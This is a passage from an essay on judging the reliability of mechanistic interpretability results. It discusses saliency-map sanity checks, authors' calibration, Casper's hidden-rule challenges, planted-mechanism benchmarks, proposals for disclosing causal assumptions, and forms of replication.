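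The other study concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as this happens. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly did.

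Some methods gave results that were easy to misread. With integrated gradients, people could still make out the shape of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had replaced the trained weights in many layers with random ones, although the map's positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original map. The researchers also found that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A map that outlines the bird is therefore not enough to show that the classifier is attending to the bird, because some methods will draw that outline whatever the classifier is doing.

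*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the sanity check's results depend on the images. In the tasks built for the paper, each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed the check. The 2018 result is still a good reason not to trust a map just because it looks sensible, but it is now a weaker reason to reject a particular method.

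### When confidence is worth something

Authors know things their readers don't, including which experiments failed, which rival explanations they abandoned, and how hard they tried to disprove their own. If they report their confidence honestly, it could summarise much of this knowledge.

Differences in confidence within a paper may be especially useful. Gao and colleagues were confident in their account of how a network closes quotation marks but only "reasonably confident" in that of how it counts brackets. The same people applied the same standards to both, so the difference probably reflects the evidence. Authors also have more to lose by admitting doubt than by offering assurances, so their doubts deserve more weight.

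A reader needs to know the authors' record to judge how much weight their overall confidence deserves. Suppose a researcher has explained many networks whose workings someone else already knew, and she was confident in 80% of the explanations that turned out to be right and 20% of those that turned out to be wrong. Her confidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it would raise a reader's probability that a new explanation is right from 30% to 63%. If she had been confident in 80% of both groups, her confidence would give the reader no reason to change that probability, however eminent she was.

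Hardly anyone in the field has such a record, because researchers rarely learn the true answer. Someone has to hide an answer in advance.

### Recovering a hidden rule

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, then at MIT, trained two small networks on secret rules and challenged others to recover the rules from the networks. He explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he wanted a test on tasks the researchers had not picked themselves. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first challenge and, with a reservation, the second.

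The first network sorts images of handwritten digits into two classes. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports that 48 of the 200 neurons in its second-to-last layer detect similarity to one particular image of a 1, 31 detect similarity to that image's negative, and 121 do nothing. The network chooses class 1 if either group of detectors responds strongly, and class 0 otherwise.

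Their rule compares an image x with the reference image c by adding up x(c − ½) over all the pixels, and assigns class 0 to a middle range of values. Casper's rule used the total difference in brightness between the images and also assigned class 0 to a middle range. The rules look different, but if brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every pixel of c is fully black or white, then

$$\sum_i |x_i - c_i| = \sum_i c_i - 2\sum_i x_i\left(c_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

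The first sum on the right is the same for every image, so both rules sort images by the same quantity. Casper confirmed the solution. The recovered rule agreed with 96.2% of the network's labels, and causal scrubbing preserved 93% to 94% of the labels. The explanation also predicted which images each group of detectors should matter for. Ablating the detectors for the negative image reduced performance to chance on images that resembled it, but barely affected performance on images that resembled the 1.

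The result is a weaker test of circuit analysis because Casper had supplied the reference image as a hint, and someone else used it to find the rule by experimenting only with the network's inputs and outputs. Casper is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 into two classes. Casper's rule combined conditions on squares and square roots with a remainder after division by 8. In a follow-up, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argue that the network mostly memorised its training examples in compressed form and filled in the gaps between them, and never learned this rule. Two directions in the residual stream each act as a filter, and the network assigns a pair to class 1 when it passes both. The filters reproduced 97.4% of the network's labels.

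Casper accepted this "with an asterisk". He thought the explanation was thorough, but it didn't recover the rule or show why the network's mistakes cluster near curved boundaries between the classes. He also warned that if networks often interpolate between examples instead of learning a neat program, researchers who expect to find a program may be looking for the wrong thing.

The two solutions are much better evidence of skill than two explanations of tasks the authors had chosen themselves, but they are a very short record. Several other people who tried the challenges told Casper they were stuck, and nobody counted how many confident answers were wrong. The hidden answer was only the labelling rule, so matching it could not establish how the transformer worked inside. A separate analysis, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, describes the same network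 rather differently.

Authors usually leave failed approaches out of their write-ups. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn state that they left out all the wrong paths they took, which included studying attention patterns, patching attention results and ablating neurons. Few authors disclose such omissions, so readers of an ordinary paper can't tell how many approaches failed.

Similar puzzles still appear. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* has published small networks monthly for people to reverse-engineer, although solvers know the task and have to find only the algorithm. The trading firm Jane Street published a network without saying what it computed, and its *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes how one solver worked it out, including the wrong turns. Puzzles like these would provide a record of calibration only if organisers asked entrants for a probability with each answer and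 published the failures too.

### Planting the answer

Another way to know which algorithm a network runs is to build the algorithm into it. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a human-written program into a transformer's weights. InterpBench, a collection from 2024, instead contains networks trained to make chosen components carry out the steps of a known algorithm.

Researchers can use networks with planted mechanisms to measure how often a test passes correct explanations and how often it passes wrong ones. The first rate divided by the second is the test's likelihood ratio. Suppose they plant 100 mechanisms and write a correct explanation and a plausible wrong one for each. If the test passes 90 of the correct explanations and 30 of the wrong ones, its ratio is 3. Without planted mechanisms, they could only guess how often it passes wrong explanations.

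The results so far are mixed. The hard-coded circuits passed the strictest tests that Shi and colleagues ran. Mueller and colleagues tried several search methods on a planted IOI circuit. The best method ranked the true edges well, but patching each edge individually did worse than chance.

How far these results apply to ordinarily trained networks is uncertain. A compiled network is unusually tidy, with a separate place for each variable. Training a network towards a chosen algorithm makes its weights look more natural, but the training is still unusual, and ordinary training might never have produced that algorithm. Using ordinarily trained networks instead would bring back the problem researchers were trying to avoid, which is that they can't be sure what such a network has learned.

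Recovering a planted mechanism is a fairly easy test for a method. If a method fails this test, we should trust it less on ordinary networks, unless the failure comes from something specific to how researchers planted the mechanism.

### Auditing what papers disclose

Two position papers from 2026 try to give readers more to rely on than the authors' assurance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want authors to state what must be true for an experiment to support a causal claim. For the IOI circuit, they list three assumptions: the circuit contains every pathway the behaviour uses, patching doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway, and the logit difference measures the right thing.

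Lin and Liu examined ten papers that they chose by hand. None had a section on the assumptions its causal claims depend on, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the score from those assumptions. Three added caveats about the score but didn't separate the two either, and two separated them clearly. Lin and Liu found only three partial tests of an assumption and no full ones.

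They then extended the audit to 30 papers. Again they found no section dedicated to assumptions, and between 19 and 26 papers substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how the auditors settled disagreements. But the two people who coded these papers read only the titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract would rarely mention such a section even if the paper had one, so finding none in 30 papers adds little to finding none in ten. The coders also agreed only weakly about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26).

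Some of the audit's individual judgements are also open to question. It records no test or sensitivity analysis for the IOI study, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit to be incomplete, and reported finding some. Its leading example of a hidden assumption is the subspace illusion described by Makelov and colleagues, but Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute how to interpret that result. Lin and Liu say that their sample can't show how common the problem is and that their case rests on the principle. The principle is sound, because a reader can't judge whether an assumption is plausible without knowing what it is.

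Under their proposal, researchers would state in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, on what basis. In the main text, they would number their assumptions, state what result would count against each core one, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan and colleagues argue that researchers should keep checking claims after publication. They open with the dispute over permutation networks, where both conflicting papers had passed peer review. They propose a shared platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and corrections too small for a paper, and where each claim would link to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would warn everyone following a claim that depended on it.

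When Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula for modular addition fitted a network that averages its inputs, such a system could have alerted anyone relying on that fit as evidence for the clock. At present, corrections like this are scattered across papers, forum posts and private messages. But the platform has no users yet, and checking other people's results brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial contributions would help.

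A weakness of both proposals is that authors can satisfy a checklist without thinking. If every paper includes the same paragraph of assumptions, that paragraph has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change a reader's confidence. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and want reviewers to distinguish substantive statements from boilerplate, which still relies on the reviewers' judgement. Lan and colleagues warn that guidelines can create a false sense of rigour, and would treat them as a minimum, not as proof of quality.

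Others object that the field is too young to fix its standards, or that results matter more than procedure. If an explanation lets engineers steer a model successfully, they may not care whether the paper listed its assumptions. Lan and colleagues reply that someone still has to define success and check that the benchmark resembles real use. Even a young field can state its assumptions, since doing so doesn't commit anyone to a particular method. A requirement to run a specific test would be harder to defend, because researchers have often found flaws in such tests.

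### What each kind of replication adds

A single study may be limited to one network, trained from one random seed and examined on one dataset by one analyst. Repeating the study with a new network, seed, dataset or analyst guards against a different mistake in each case.

| What changes | What a repeat can reveal |
|---|---|
| Dataset | The explanation fits only the prompts the researchers happened to use |
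| Seed | Another training run of the same design produces a different mechanism |
| Network | The mechanism depends on the network's size or architecture |
| Analyst | The result depends on choices that another competent person would make differently |

Testing on a second dataset is usually the easiest check, and neuron 221 shows how much it can change a conclusion. Causal measurements need this check too. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* warns that an average effect can mislead because it depends on the choice of dataset. Suppose ablating a head raises the logit difference by 1 on questions and lowers it by 1 on statements. The average effect is +0.6 in a dataset with 80% questions and −0.6 in one with 20% questions, so two teams could both measure correctly and report opposite effects.

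More prompts of the same kind would only make each team surer of its own average. A useful second dataset differs in some way that might matter to the mechanism. The same applies to the choice of task. Mueller and colleagues included two tasks in their benchmark that researchers had not studied heavily, because they were concerned that the field might otherwise tune its methods to a few familiar examples.

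Training with new seeds tests whether the explanation describes what this network design tends to learn or only what one copy learned. Wu and colleagues' account of permutation multiplication fitted 55 of their 100 networks. If they had trained only one, it would have had a roughly even chance of fitting, and they could not have discovered that many others didn't. An explanation can be right about the network it describes even if no other seed produces the same mechanism, so failure on new seeds limits the claim but does not refute it.

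Changing the network's size or architecture tests a broader claim, so a failure does less damage to the original claim. For instance, Wang and colleagues found that some heads behaved differently in GPT-2 medium, but that doesn't make their account of GPT-2 small wrong.

A second analyst is the best check on the choices that make the authors' confidence so uninformative. Mahale's thousands of analyses of one task show how often those choices can change the answer. Competitions such as the one in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* compare many teams' methods within one evaluation framework, but that framework fixes choices that independent analysts might make differently. To check an explanation, the second analyst should receive the network and the behaviour but not the published account, and should write down her own explanation before comparing the two. She may find what she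 now expects if she has read the first paper, and may repeat the same mistakes if she uses the same software with the same settings.
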